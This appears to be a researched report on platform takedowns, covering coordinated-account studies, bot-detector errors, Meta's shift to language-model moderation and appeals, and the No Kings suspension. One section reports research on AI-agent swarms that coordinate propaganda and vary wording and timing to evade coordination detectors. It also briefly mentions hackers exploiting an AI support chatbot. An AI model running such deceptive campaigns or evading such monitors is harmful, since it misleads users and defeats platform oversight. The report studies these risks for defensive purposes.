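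The researchers looked for misleading posts among the 191 that at least five accounts in the same group had retweeted. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, flagged 12, and one researcher checked those against published fact-checks. The paper does not mention a similar check of the other 179, so the model may have missed some misleading posts.

The 12 posts made only three claims. Five alleged that Al Jazeera had staged footage of dead bodies in Gaza, but the clip came from a 2013 student protest in Egypt. One falsely reported that Shani Louk, a German-Israeli woman abducted on 7 October, was alive in a Gaza hospital. The other six concerned the October 2023 explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital. They asserted or implied that Israel had struck the hospital, or treated deleted posts by Israeli accounts as proof. Elmas and colleagues counted contested claims as misleading, and they note that independent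 investigations still disagree about this explosion. A platform that suspended people over these six posts would be punishing them for treating an unresolved question as settled.

The researchers conclude that misleading posts were concentrated in a few groups. When they randomly assigned the "misleading" label to 12 of the 191 posts, all 12 fell within three or fewer groups only 3.9% of the time. However, this test counts posts that repeat the same claim as independent evidence. Three claims that each circulated in one group would look concentrated even without a wider pattern. The hospital group also spread one of the contested claims, but it did so by copying text, so its posts never reached the five-retweet threshold and the researchers did not assess them.

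The most important finding for takedowns, which doesn't depend on this test, is that most of the groups were not known to have spread anything false. Even in the Khamenei group, only six of the 86 widely retweeted posts had been judged misleading. Suspending every coordinated account would therefore silence a lot of lawful campaigning.

### Toxic language and fear are poor substitutes for fact-checking

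Checking claims takes time, so a platform might prefer to look for hostile or frightening language instead. Elmas and colleagues used software to score every tweet for toxicity and emotion, then compared each coordinated group with ordinary users.

The eight accounts that spread the Al Jazeera claim were less toxic than ordinary users, and their emotional language did not stand out. Their posts looked like fact-checks, and they also shared some genuine corrections. Toxicity was most elevated in the Hizb ut-Tahrir group and fear in the Tanzeem-e-Islami group, but neither group had amplified a post judged misleading.

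Across the 11 groups, the number of misleading posts had a correlation of 0.32 with toxicity and −0.05 with fear, neither distinguishable from chance. With so few groups, only a correlation of about 0.6 or more would be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate relationship with toxicity remains possible. The scoring software is also less reliable in languages such as Hindi and Indonesian. Still, a rule that suspended the most toxic or fearful groups would have suspended the wrong ones here and missed the false fact-checks.

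### Removing the accounts in a simulation

Elmas and colleagues then repeated the dismantling test that DeVerna and colleagues had run on superspreaders, using two rankings of the accounts. In their data, 178 coordinated accounts had reshared the 12 misleading posts a total of 237 times. For the first ranking, they assumed that the platform already knew which posts were misleading, and they put the accounts that had reshared those posts most often at the top.

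| Accounts removed | Misleading reshares removed | Expected from random choice among the 178 | Posts with no coordinated reshares left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18.6% | 5.1% | 5 of 12 |
| 30 | 37.1% | 16.9% | 5 of 12 |

The second ranking assumed no such knowledge and ordered accounts by how often they had reshared any of the 191 popular posts. The most active accounts had mostly shared advocacy, so removing up to 30 of them eliminated far fewer misleading reshares than removals under the first ranking and did not fully suppress any misleading post. Full suppression is a demanding standard, because a post fails it if even one coordinated resharer remains.

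The paper's counts imply that the first nine accounts removed were all eight members of the fact-checking group, each of whom had reshared all five Al Jazeera posts, and one account from outside the group. That explains why five posts disappeared at once and why the next 21 removals suppressed no others. Targeting worked best on a small, closed group whose members all reshared the same posts.

The 147 accounts outside the top 31 had each reshared just one misleading post. To eliminate the remaining 62% of reshares, a platform would have to suspend all of them, many probably for a post about the hospital.

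Even these figures overstate what a takedown would achieve, because they count only reshares by coordinated accounts. Twitter users retweeted the false report about Shani Louk 691 times in the data, and the Indonesian group made only 44 of those retweets. Suspending the group would have left 647, or about 94%. It would have prevented more if some of the other users found the post through the group, but the study did not trace how users found it. The study also left out replacement accounts and the three groups that spread their messages by copying text.

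How much coordinated accounts add to a cascade seems to vary by campaign. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, examined 49,331 retweet cascades from the 2019 British election. They counted how many other users retweeted directly from a coordinated account, then calculated how many users the same number of accounts could have reached from the best possible positions. The coordinated accounts had limited influence.

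The researchers also simulated the spread of messages from accounts that a platform had removed for taking part in state-backed campaigns. In several of these campaigns, the accounts reached at least as many people as the best-placed users in the network would have. Di Marco and colleagues had to infer the British cascade trees from follower links and timing, so the trees are uncertain. The results still suggest that a platform should measure a group's influence before assuming that removing the group will contain a cascade.

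### People mistaken for bots

A coordination network shows that accounts act alike but doesn't show whether they are fake. A platform might therefore add a bot detector, but older evidence suggests that these tools often mistake people for bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) tested Botometer, the detector that researchers had used most. In April 2018, Botometer classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4%, possibly because its developers had added those accounts to its training data as examples of humans. In tests that month, it still misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa.

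Botometer also missed many real bots, including 61% of those in one public collection. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) had already reported both false positives and false negatives.

Gallwitz and Kreil then looked at hundreds of accounts that Botometer had flagged in realistic conditions, such as among the followers of German political parties. They found no social bots, which they defined as automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to ordinary people. Part of the problem was that Botometer's main score assumed about half of the accounts it examined were bots.

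These results don't show that every detector is this bad. Facebook's DEC, which used data on devices and connections that outsiders lack, was far more precise. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) attributes many of the field's contradictory findings to factual errors, biased citation and poor methods, which suggests caution about the whole debate.

Newer research has not solved the problem of how to test bot detectors. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors often get inflated scores because researchers test them on randomly chosen accounts. The paper recommends testing them on harmless people who post as often as bots, since detectors are most likely to confuse these people with bots. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) used English tweets from 2017 and 2018 and imitated AI-written bots by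 altering that data. No public collection of confirmed bots run by language models existed, so outside researchers could not measure how well detectors recognise such bots.

People can help detect bots, but not reliably. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, used data from a five-day experiment on a specially built social network. Of the 225 people who signed up, 86 participated actively, alongside 80 bots trained to spread messages without getting caught. Combining the participants' reports with AI predictions worked better than either alone. Native English speakers scored 0.52 and other participants 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. A platform that relied on user reports could therefore make more mistakes in communities where people often use a second language.

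The experiment also shows how bot operators can prepare for takedowns. Each of the four campaigns started with five active accounts and 15 in reserve, which its software could activate after suspensions.

### AI accounts that avoid looking alike

The groups in the Israel-Hamas study used simple methods, copying texts and retweeting the same few accounts. Language models make it easy to vary both. In the Science policy article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories. The agents work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. Such agents would meet the strict definition of autonomous agents, unlike the fixed pipelines that platforms use to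 catch them.

Coordination detectors look for accounts too similar to be independent. A swarm can avoid this similarity if each account has its own slang, profile picture and posting rhythm. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites research showing that coordinated accounts already adjust their timing and language to imitate genuine communities.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how much this weakens detection. They inserted fake campaigns written by a language model into real data from up to 195 Telegram channels covering the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts. The campaigns never appeared on Telegram. Because they knew which channels were fake, they could count every error. The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

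| What the detector compares | Easy campaign | After the campaign adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copy a text | 0.36 to 0.53 when each rewords it |
| Posting times | 0.95 to 0.97 when channels post within five minutes | 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread posts over six hours |
| Meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87 to 0.94 with one vague post a day |

Comparing meaning is clearly the best of these methods, and it worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But despite its scores of 0.87 to 0.94, at most one of the ten channels it ranks as most suspicious would belong to a campaign. To catch eight of the ten channels in the hardest campaign, the detector would also flag 16.6% of ordinary channels, which is about 32 channels, or four for every campaign channel it catches.

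The mistakes were also politically uneven. The detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and 16% of pro-Russian ones, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A simpler detector based on shared words had a very different bias during the Iran-Israel war of June 2025, flagging 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so these percentages are rough. Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain that channels relaying the same news agencies or official sources can look like a campaign. An apparently neutral rule about similarity could therefore mainly affect one side of a conflict, and changing the detector could change which side is affected.

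A simulation led by the University of Southern California gives a more hopeful result for detection. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put ten AI operators on a simulated social network with 40 AI agents playing ordinary users. The operators had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In one version they knew only this goal, in another they also knew their teammates, and in a third they also met regularly to vote on strategy.

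When operators were told only who their teammates were, they coordinated almost as much as when they also voted. The share of their reshares that went to one another rose from 82% to 96%, compared with 94% with voting. Nobody had told them how to coordinate, so a platform that looked only for a central controller could miss such a campaign. But the operators still left traces. The similarity between the posts they reshared was 0.28 to 0.35, compared with 0.11 among ordinary agents, and their own posts were also much more alike in meaning.

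The university's article *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports consistent results with 500 agents and says the researchers advise platforms to watch how accounts behave together. However, Orlando and colleagues did not ask the operators to hide, and all the agents ran on the same language model. The simulation therefore shows that AI accounts can coordinate by themselves, but not that detectors would catch accounts that try to avoid looking alike.

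Ordinary users' use of AI could make detection even harder. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated their test in a simulated Telegram where a language model also wrote most of the ordinary channels' posts. These channels were about 40 times as alike as real ones, by the researchers' measure. The detector based on meaning could catch 80% of the campaign channels only by also flagging more than half of the ordinary ones. Real users are far more varied, but they may become less so as more of them write with the same few models.

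Schroeder and colleagues recommend constant monitoring for suspicious coordination, with public audits, instead of judging whether posts are true. This would spare platforms many disputes about truth, but in the Israel-Hamas study, coordination alone did not identify the groups spreading false claims, so a platform trying to stop a false story still has to check the claim. Platforms can look for fake accounts without judging what they post, provided they can tell them from a genuine grassroots campaign, which Schroeder and colleagues admit is difficult.

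Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably came from a swarm and let each user hide them or move them down the feed. Someone the software mistook for part of a swarm would lose some of their audience but keep their account.

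## Meta's move to language models for account bans

When software wrongly identifies someone on Facebook or Instagram as a rule-breaker, that person may lose their account for good, along with its photos, messages and customers. During 2026, Meta began using large language models to make many of the decisions its human reviewers used to make, including some about which accounts to ban.

Few of these bans involve cascades. Meta's plans focus on scams, impersonation, sexual solicitation and drug sales, and the best-known wrongful bans followed accusations of fraud or child exploitation. These bans are still relevant to takedowns aimed at harmful stories, because a platform would probably use the same kind of model, rules about linked accounts and appeals process for both. Judging a story may also be harder, because software can compare an image with a list of known illegal images, but no such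 list exists for a new rumour.

### What the models took over

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), these systems use large language models.

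Meta's older automation limited how fast accounts could act, matched posts against known violations, and used classifiers to estimate whether new material broke a rule. The newer systems can weigh several signs together. In one of Meta's examples, someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step would look harmless to a human reviewer, but the AI identified the combination as an account takeover.

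Meta wrote that people would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Elsewhere that month, it promised that people would make the final decision on such appeals. The "key role" wording is weaker because someone could play a key role by checking a sample of the software's decisions, without deciding any particular user's case.

By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta wanted to reach 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). These figures cover cases that used to go to people, and there is no separate figure for account bans. Software already made most account bans. In the first half of 2025, Instagram closed 43.7 million accounts in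 the EU, 92% of them automatically, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025). The language models are therefore mainly taking over cases that older software had left to people.

Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The models may therefore have learned any mistakes that reviewers made consistently. Some employees think Meta is making the change too fast and lacks adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta disputes. One insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says the models still remove or hide harmless posts. Drecksler (2026) reports that Meta cut its moderators for the EU from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 by August.

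### What "13% fewer errors" could mean

Meta says that in tests since March, its language models have made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Without the reviewers' error rate, these figures don't show how many bans are wrongful. If reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong, 13% fewer errors would still leave 87,000 per million decisions, compared with 870 if reviewers get 0.1% wrong.

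The total number of errors also depends on how many decisions the company makes. Suppose people make 1 million decisions and get 10% wrong, which is 100,000 errors. The models get 8.7% wrong, but because they are faster and cheaper, the company uses them for 1.2 million decisions, which results in 104,400 errors. At these error rates, the total rises whenever the number of decisions grows by more than about 15%.

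It is also unclear what Meta counts as an error. If the figure includes violations that reviewers miss, both of Meta's claims could be true even if the models remove many more harmless posts. In the invented example below, 200,000 of 1 million posts break the rules.

| | Human reviewers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 160,000 | 176,000 |
| Violations missed | 40,000 | 24,000 |
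| Harmless posts removed | 10,000 | 19,500 |
| All errors | 50,000 | 43,500 |

The models find 10% more violations and make 13% fewer errors, yet they remove almost twice as many harmless posts. Meta's error count must therefore include something other than wrongful removals.

Meta's results were more impressive in early tests on sexual solicitation, where the new systems found twice as many violations as review teams and had a mistake rate more than 60% lower. For example, if the teams got 10% of 1,000 removals wrong, they would make 100 mistakes, while software that got 4% of 2,000 removals wrong would make 80. But if the average improvement across all categories is 13%, the models may do little better than people in some categories, or even worse. The important categories for account bans are fraud and child safety, and the average does not show how the models perform on either. Comparing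 the models with people also does not show whether the models make fewer mistakes than the older software behind most bans.

### Wrongful bans in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, more than 500 people told the BBC that Meta had banned their accounts and that they could not appeal or reach anyone at the company. Meta frequently reversed the bans that the BBC asked about, according to the BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Journalists tend to pick the cases that look most unfair, so these reversals don't show how often Meta bans accounts by mistake. But they suggest that Meta's appeals process had missed mistakes that a second look could find.

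The New York Times described several more cases in July 2026, including that of Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. In 2025, Meta banned six of her Facebook and Instagram accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She searched the group's photo archive but found nothing that could have triggered the ban. Then she remembered that Meta had warned her about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore, although she lives in Atlanta. Constantin reports that she sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success. Sponsors began to doubt that her 17-year-old organisation was genuine, because the account they could now find had only 500 followers.

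Camille Hanson and her husband teach English online from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta accused her of fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and said she could not request another review. Roberto Suarez, an influencer with more than 500,000 followers, lost his account, got it back, lost it again over an alleged copyright violation, and recovered it after the newspaper asked about the second ban.

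The newspaper asked Meta about five banned accounts, including Rodney's and the Hansons'. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times report, Meta concluded that it had wrongly banned two of the five and rightly banned one, and that hackers had taken over the other two. Meta restored the hacked accounts, including Rodney's, but maintained that it had been right to ban them because the hackers had broken its child safety rules. Rodney's ban would therefore probably not count as an error in Meta's figures, even though she had done nothing wrong.

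Meta also replied that its older AI tools had banned all five accounts. This is plausible, because Rodney lost hers in 2025 and the Hansons lost theirs in the month Meta announced the new systems. These cases are therefore poor evidence against the language models, though a sample of five accounts chosen by journalists can't support the models either. Meta's reply covers only the original bans, not who or what rejected the appeals.

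More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. Meta had banned many of them for allegedly sharing child exploitation material. The group behind the petition, People Over Platforms, has a stake in the issue because it offers to help users recover accounts.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about content, had no power over banned accounts until Meta referred one to it as a pilot. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. People at Meta decided to ban him after the journalist complained to employees she knew. They removed only a post containing a sexual insult after their first review, but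 found the threats in a second review and banned him permanently.

The Board agreed with the ban but criticised much of the process around it. Meta had failed to review clear threats promptly, and a victim without contacts at the company would have had no recourse. Reviewers also lacked a clear framework for deciding which violations justify an immediate permanent ban. Users could not easily learn the rules, since one Meta page said a 30-day posting restriction applied after five strikes and another page said ten.

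Meta had restricted the man's account ten times, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live. Instagram has no temporary suspension for breaking its rules, so users can keep posting until they lose their accounts permanently. Most of a false story's spread can happen within hours or days. A short suspension could stop someone from resharing the story during that time, and if imposed by mistake, it would do much less damage than a mistaken permanent ban.

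The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission. Many came from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. Others said they had been unable to appeal, or that their appeals were rejected within moments. The Board acknowledges that these reports are anecdotal, so they show that the complaint is common but not how often it is justified. The Board examined only one ban, an extreme case that Meta had chosen.

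Because the case was a pilot, the Board set out principles instead of formal recommendations. It said platforms should tell banned users which rule they broke and what part automation played, let them explain themselves in writing, and publish the number of bans under each kind of rule. The scale of enforcement makes such figures important. McConnell, a Board member, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for legitimate reasons and many inexplicably. The Board still has no mandate to take cases about account bans from users.

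### When one ban takes every account

Moving from a banned account to others with the same owner is a simple form of network traversal, meant to stop a banned user from continuing on a spare account. In the Oversight Board's case, Meta also disabled the man's linked accounts, two of which had posted about the same journalist.

If the first ban is wrong, however, removing the linked accounts makes the mistake worse. Suppose an innocent person has six accounts, and software has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others. If the platform removes only flagged accounts, the person loses 0.06 accounts on average. If one flag removes all six, the person has a 5.9% chance of losing everything, and the average loss rises to 0.35 accounts, almost six times as many. People who run several businesses or community pages are most at risk.

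A hacker who takes over one account can also cause its owner to lose their other accounts. In May 2026, hackers exploited Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. There is no report that Meta then banned the owners, but Rodney's case shows how that could happen.

The effects can spread across platforms. In the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), one user describes losing an Instagram account of more than 15 years and a Threads account after copyright complaints. Other commenters had opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes customer support. Some then lost those accounts too, because Meta forbids banned users from opening new ones.

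An automated takedown of a false story could do similar damage if it followed the same links. Someone who reshared the story from a personal account might also lose a shop's page and a neighbourhood group, even though neither had spread it.

### When software also hears the appeal

A second review is useful only if it can reach a different answer. Suppose a platform wrongly bans 1,000 people and all of them appeal. An independent reviewer who is right 90% of the time would restore about 900 accounts. If the same model reviews the same evidence again, it will restore almost none, even if it is also right 90% of the time overall, because these are the cases it got wrong. The Oversight Board makes the same point about appeals that repeat the original automated process.

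Automated appeals could work better. A different model might catch some of the mistakes, and even the same model could change its decision if it received new information, such as the user's explanation or evidence of a hack. The Board therefore wants platforms to consider users' written reasons and prioritize human review in borderline cases. It considers this especially important when a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

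Meta was already deciding appeals quickly before it introduced the language models. In the first half of 2025, it took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints from Facebook and Instagram users about action against their own posts or accounts. That leaves little time to investigate a possible hack, though it does not prove that software made the decisions.

Since March 2026, Meta's AI support assistant has helped users see why Meta removed their content, what appeal options they have and what happens next. Constantin reports that months after the announcement, Meta laid off thousands of employees, including people who had worked on account decisions and appeals. In October, TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* described how Jasmine Ault had lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts, which held 20 years of memories, and could reach only AI chatbots.

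### Appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives people in the EU rights that most Meta users elsewhere lack. A platform that removes or restricts content must give the user a "statement of reasons" that identifies the law or rule involved, as the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains. Users can also complain to the platform about account restrictions, and it must promptly review its decision. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise these reviews and forbids platforms from deciding them solely by automated means.

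Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the platform, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Hughes (2026) notes in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that this must be free or cost only a nominal fee. Meta told the Hansons they could not request another review. Because they live in Portugal, they could still have gone to such a body, although its decision would not have bound Meta.

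Since the Act took effect, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them, the European Commission reported in February 2026. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports a higher rate for the second half of 2025. These figures cover all kinds of moderation, but the reversal rates for account decisions are similar. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) has the most recent figures on account suspensions from an outside body.

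| Appeals | Period | Number | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| To large platforms, about any decision | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| To Meta, about closed Instagram accounts | January to June 2025 | 11.9 million | 39% |
| To Appeals Centre Europe, about suspended accounts, where it reviewed the content | June 2025 to March 2026 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The last row covers few cases because platforms rarely sent the Appeals Centre the content it needed. The Centre received more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, and more than 5,000 were within its scope. For each of those, it asked the platform for the last post that had supposedly broken the rules. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. The Centre could review only 20 Instagram suspensions, and it overturned six of them.

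When a platform sends nothing for 30 days, the Appeals Centre may decide in the user's favour by default. Such a decision does not assess whether the ban was right, and the platform can ignore it. The Appeals Centre also excludes cases involving hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it would have excluded Rodney's case on both grounds even if she had lived in Europe.

Default decisions can also make platforms look less accurate than they are. Maynard counts 7,770 disputes that outside bodies decided in the second half of 2025, 85.5% of them against the platform. He suggests that users may escalate only their strongest cases, or that platforms may review their own decisions too leniently. Default decisions could explain much of that rate. Appeals Centre Europe decided for the user in 88% of all its cases, but in only 59% of those where it saw the content.

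### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

Suppose a platform bans 1 million accounts, 100,000 of the owners appeal, and 35,000 get their accounts back because the bans were wrong. The appeal success rate is 35% whether 50,000 or 200,000 of the million bans were wrong. In the first case, appeals corrected most of the mistakes, but in the second, more than four in five wrongly banned owners never got their accounts back.

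In the first half of 2025, Instagram received about 27 appeals for every 100 accounts it closed. Many of the accounts with no appeal were probably fake, and their operators may have opened new ones. But some could have belonged to people who missed the notice or gave up. Platforms can also penalize users who appeal too often. Maynard reports that YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025.

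Rodney's case shows that a successful appeal does not always mean the ban was a mistake, at least by the platform's definition. Meta cautions that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored", but its main accuracy indicator is based on restorations. Meta reversed 4.1% of automated actions from the first half of 2025 on Facebook and Instagram combined.

The rate for accounts was higher than that average. Instagram restored 4.6 million accounts after appeals, equal to 10.5% of the number it closed in the same period. For accounts closed for fraud and deception, the accusation against the Hansons, the rate was 26%. These percentages are approximate because some of the restored accounts had been closed earlier. The rates for posts also varied by language, from about 6% in Spanish to 22% in Danish. The software may have been less accurate in Danish, or Danish speakers may have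 appealed more often.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which rules cause the most mistakes. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that Instagram put 49% of its EU moderation decisions in the second half of 2025 into an unclear "other" category.

Random checks like those Facebook's engineers ran on DEC avoid these problems. Meta says it already audits random samples of decisions by its software and its reviewers. If it published the results for account bans, broken down by rule and by the tool that made the decision, outsiders could see how many innocent people lose their accounts and whether the language models have reduced that number.

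## The suspension of the No Kings account in October 2026

On Saturday 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against Donald Trump. The coalition especially needed the account that day because it was holding about 3,000 events across the United States to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. It got the account back after about four hours, while some people whom Meta wrongly banned waited months for theirs.

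Software suspended the account in response to sudden, rapid activity, which a platform might also use as a sign of a harmful campaign. Meta did not accuse the account of spreading a false story, so the takedown was not aimed at a cascade.

### Four hours on a Saturday afternoon

Most of the times below come from a letter that the No Kings Coalition (2026) sent to Mark Zuckerberg two days later.

| Eastern time | Event |
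|---|---|
| About 1:30 pm | Meta suspends the account, hiding the page and locking out its administrators |
| 3:03 pm | The page is visible again, and Meta admits by email that the suspension was wrong |
| 5:41 pm | Administrators can use the account again |
| Just after 6 pm | Meta gives its first public explanation |
| The next day | Meta gives a different explanation |

The organizers could not add new posts for more than two and a half hours, though visitors could still read old ones. The coalition also says that the #NoKings hashtag stopped loading on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon, which would have affected other people's posts too. Nobody appears to have confirmed this independently.

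### Meta's two explanations

Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, first said that the No Kings account had triggered automated systems by posting, sharing or commenting at very high rates in the days before the protests. He called the suspension an error and apologised. The coalition replied that it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours, according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026).

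On Sunday, Stone blamed a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which he said had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that looked like bot traffic. Reading is different from posting, sharing or commenting, so this changed his account of what triggered the suspension, although Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026), a Bloomberg report, treats it as a clarification of the first explanation. The second explanation fits better with the coalition's claim that it had posted little. Outsiders cannot check either explanation without Meta's enforcement logs, which the coalition has asked the company to release.

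Stone did not say which Claude tool it was, who was running it or why. It could have belonged to an organizer, a contractor or someone who had broken into the account.

The two sides also disagree about why Meta restored the page. Meta says an automated review found the mistake after about an hour, while the coalition says Meta acted only after "intense public backlash". If the review worked by itself, it could help any user, but if Meta was responding to public pressure, a small local group would probably have waited much longer.

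### Why a protest can look like an attack

Researchers' software had already grouped lawful campaigners because they copied the same text or retweeted the same accounts. During a protest, hundreds of volunteers may also share the same meeting points within an hour, and several administrators may log in to the same account from different cities. Spam networks and hijacked accounts can produce the same patterns.

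A rule that compares an account with its own past is especially likely to make mistakes on an important day. Suppose an organisation holds one national event a year. On each ordinary day, its account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly suspended, but on the day of the event its unusual activity raises the chance to 1 in 100. About 22% of its wrongful suspensions would then fall on that day. The overall error rate could look very low even though errors were concentrated on the day they did the most damage.

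AI assistants make the problem worse. Suppose an organizer wants to reshare the best posts from 300 local marches. Opening one page a minute would take her five hours, but an assistant could open all 300 in a few minutes, one after another. Someone copying personal data to sell, or making a list of protesters to harass, could send Instagram the same requests. An agent tracing a harmful cascade from account to account would also read pages in quick succession.

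Speed used to be fairly good evidence that no ordinary person was behind an account, but it becomes weaker evidence as more people ask software to browse for them. Platforms still have good reasons to limit rapid reading, but Meta could have blocked the tool's requests and left the page up. If it suspected a hijacking, it had a reason to lock out the administrators until it knew who was in control, but it could have done that without hiding the existing posts.

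### What a few hours can cost

If an organisation uses its account to direct people to events between 1 pm and 6 pm, a lockout from 1:30 to 5:41 takes up 84% of the useful time. Posting the next day doesn't help, because the events are over. The same lockout may be only a nuisance for a shop that sells the same things every day, since four hours is about 0.05% of a year.

The damage on 17 October was probably smaller than this example suggests. Local groups had their own accounts, many people already knew where to go, and those who missed an event could still vote later. But the lockout lasted from 10:30 am to 2:41 pm in the Pacific states, where much of the day was left. Nobody appears to have measured how many people stayed away.

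A case in Florida shows that the ordinary appeals process can be badly suited to an election. Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, was holding a rally on 27 October when Instagram suspended the page her campaign used to reach Latino voters. The notice cited rules on "account integrity" and gave her until 25 April 2027 to appeal, according to Carbonaro (2026), in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*. That deadline was 180 days away, but the election was a week away. Nixon said the page was back an hour later, according to Ferguson (2026), in *Why Did Meta Take Down This Democratic Candidate’s Instagram Page?*. Meta blamed an error in its systems, as it did with No Kings.

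Waiting for a person to review an account also gives its posts more time to spread when the account really is harmful. False stories about the 2020 US election spread within hours, so a two-hour review would have come too late for many of the posts. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court acted on a similar concern in 2022. According to Brasil de Fato, it cut the deadline for removing false content from 24 hours to two, and to one hour for the period from 48 hours before voting day until 24 hours after it.

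The choice depends on how likely the software is to be right and on how much harm each hour does. If a human review takes equally long either way, suspending the account before the review does less harm only if:

p × h > (1 − p) × c

Here p is the chance that the account is harmful, h is the harm per hour of leaving a harmful account up, and c is the harm per hour of silencing an innocent one. If p is 90%, suspending first is better unless c is more than nine times h. If p is 50%, waiting is better whenever c is greater than h. On the day of a protest or vote, c can be far higher than usual. A platform can also lower h without suspending anyone, for example by not recommending an account's posts until a person has checked them.

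The case for suspending No Kings first was weak by this test. The account belonged to a well-known organisation, which made abuse less likely, and silencing it that afternoon was unusually harmful. Most importantly, the data reading that Meta blamed was not spreading anything to other users. Waiting could still have done some harm if someone was copying personal data, but blocking the tool would have stopped the copying.

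### Brazil's court and Lula's accounts

The dispute in Brazil was mainly about restrictions on accounts and adverts, and about how Meta's AI tools handled requests and posts about the candidates. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was running for re-election against Flávio Bolsonaro, a right-wing senator. On 10 October, Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was favouring Bolsonaro. Wallace reports that the campaign accused Meta of restricting sharing of some of Lula's posts, and said automatic translation had turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president". The campaign also said WhatsApp's image generator rejected some requests involving Lula but accepted similar ones about Bolsonaro.

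Some of the errors are not in dispute. Meta attributed the image generator's behaviour to a gap in its filters. EconoTimes' *Brazil's Electoral Court Fines Meta $1.3 Million in Election Dispute* (2026), citing Gulf News, reports that Meta also acknowledged that technical errors had deactivated some of Lula's adverts. Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff admitted in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed unrelated technical glitches, anti-fraud measures and legal compliance.

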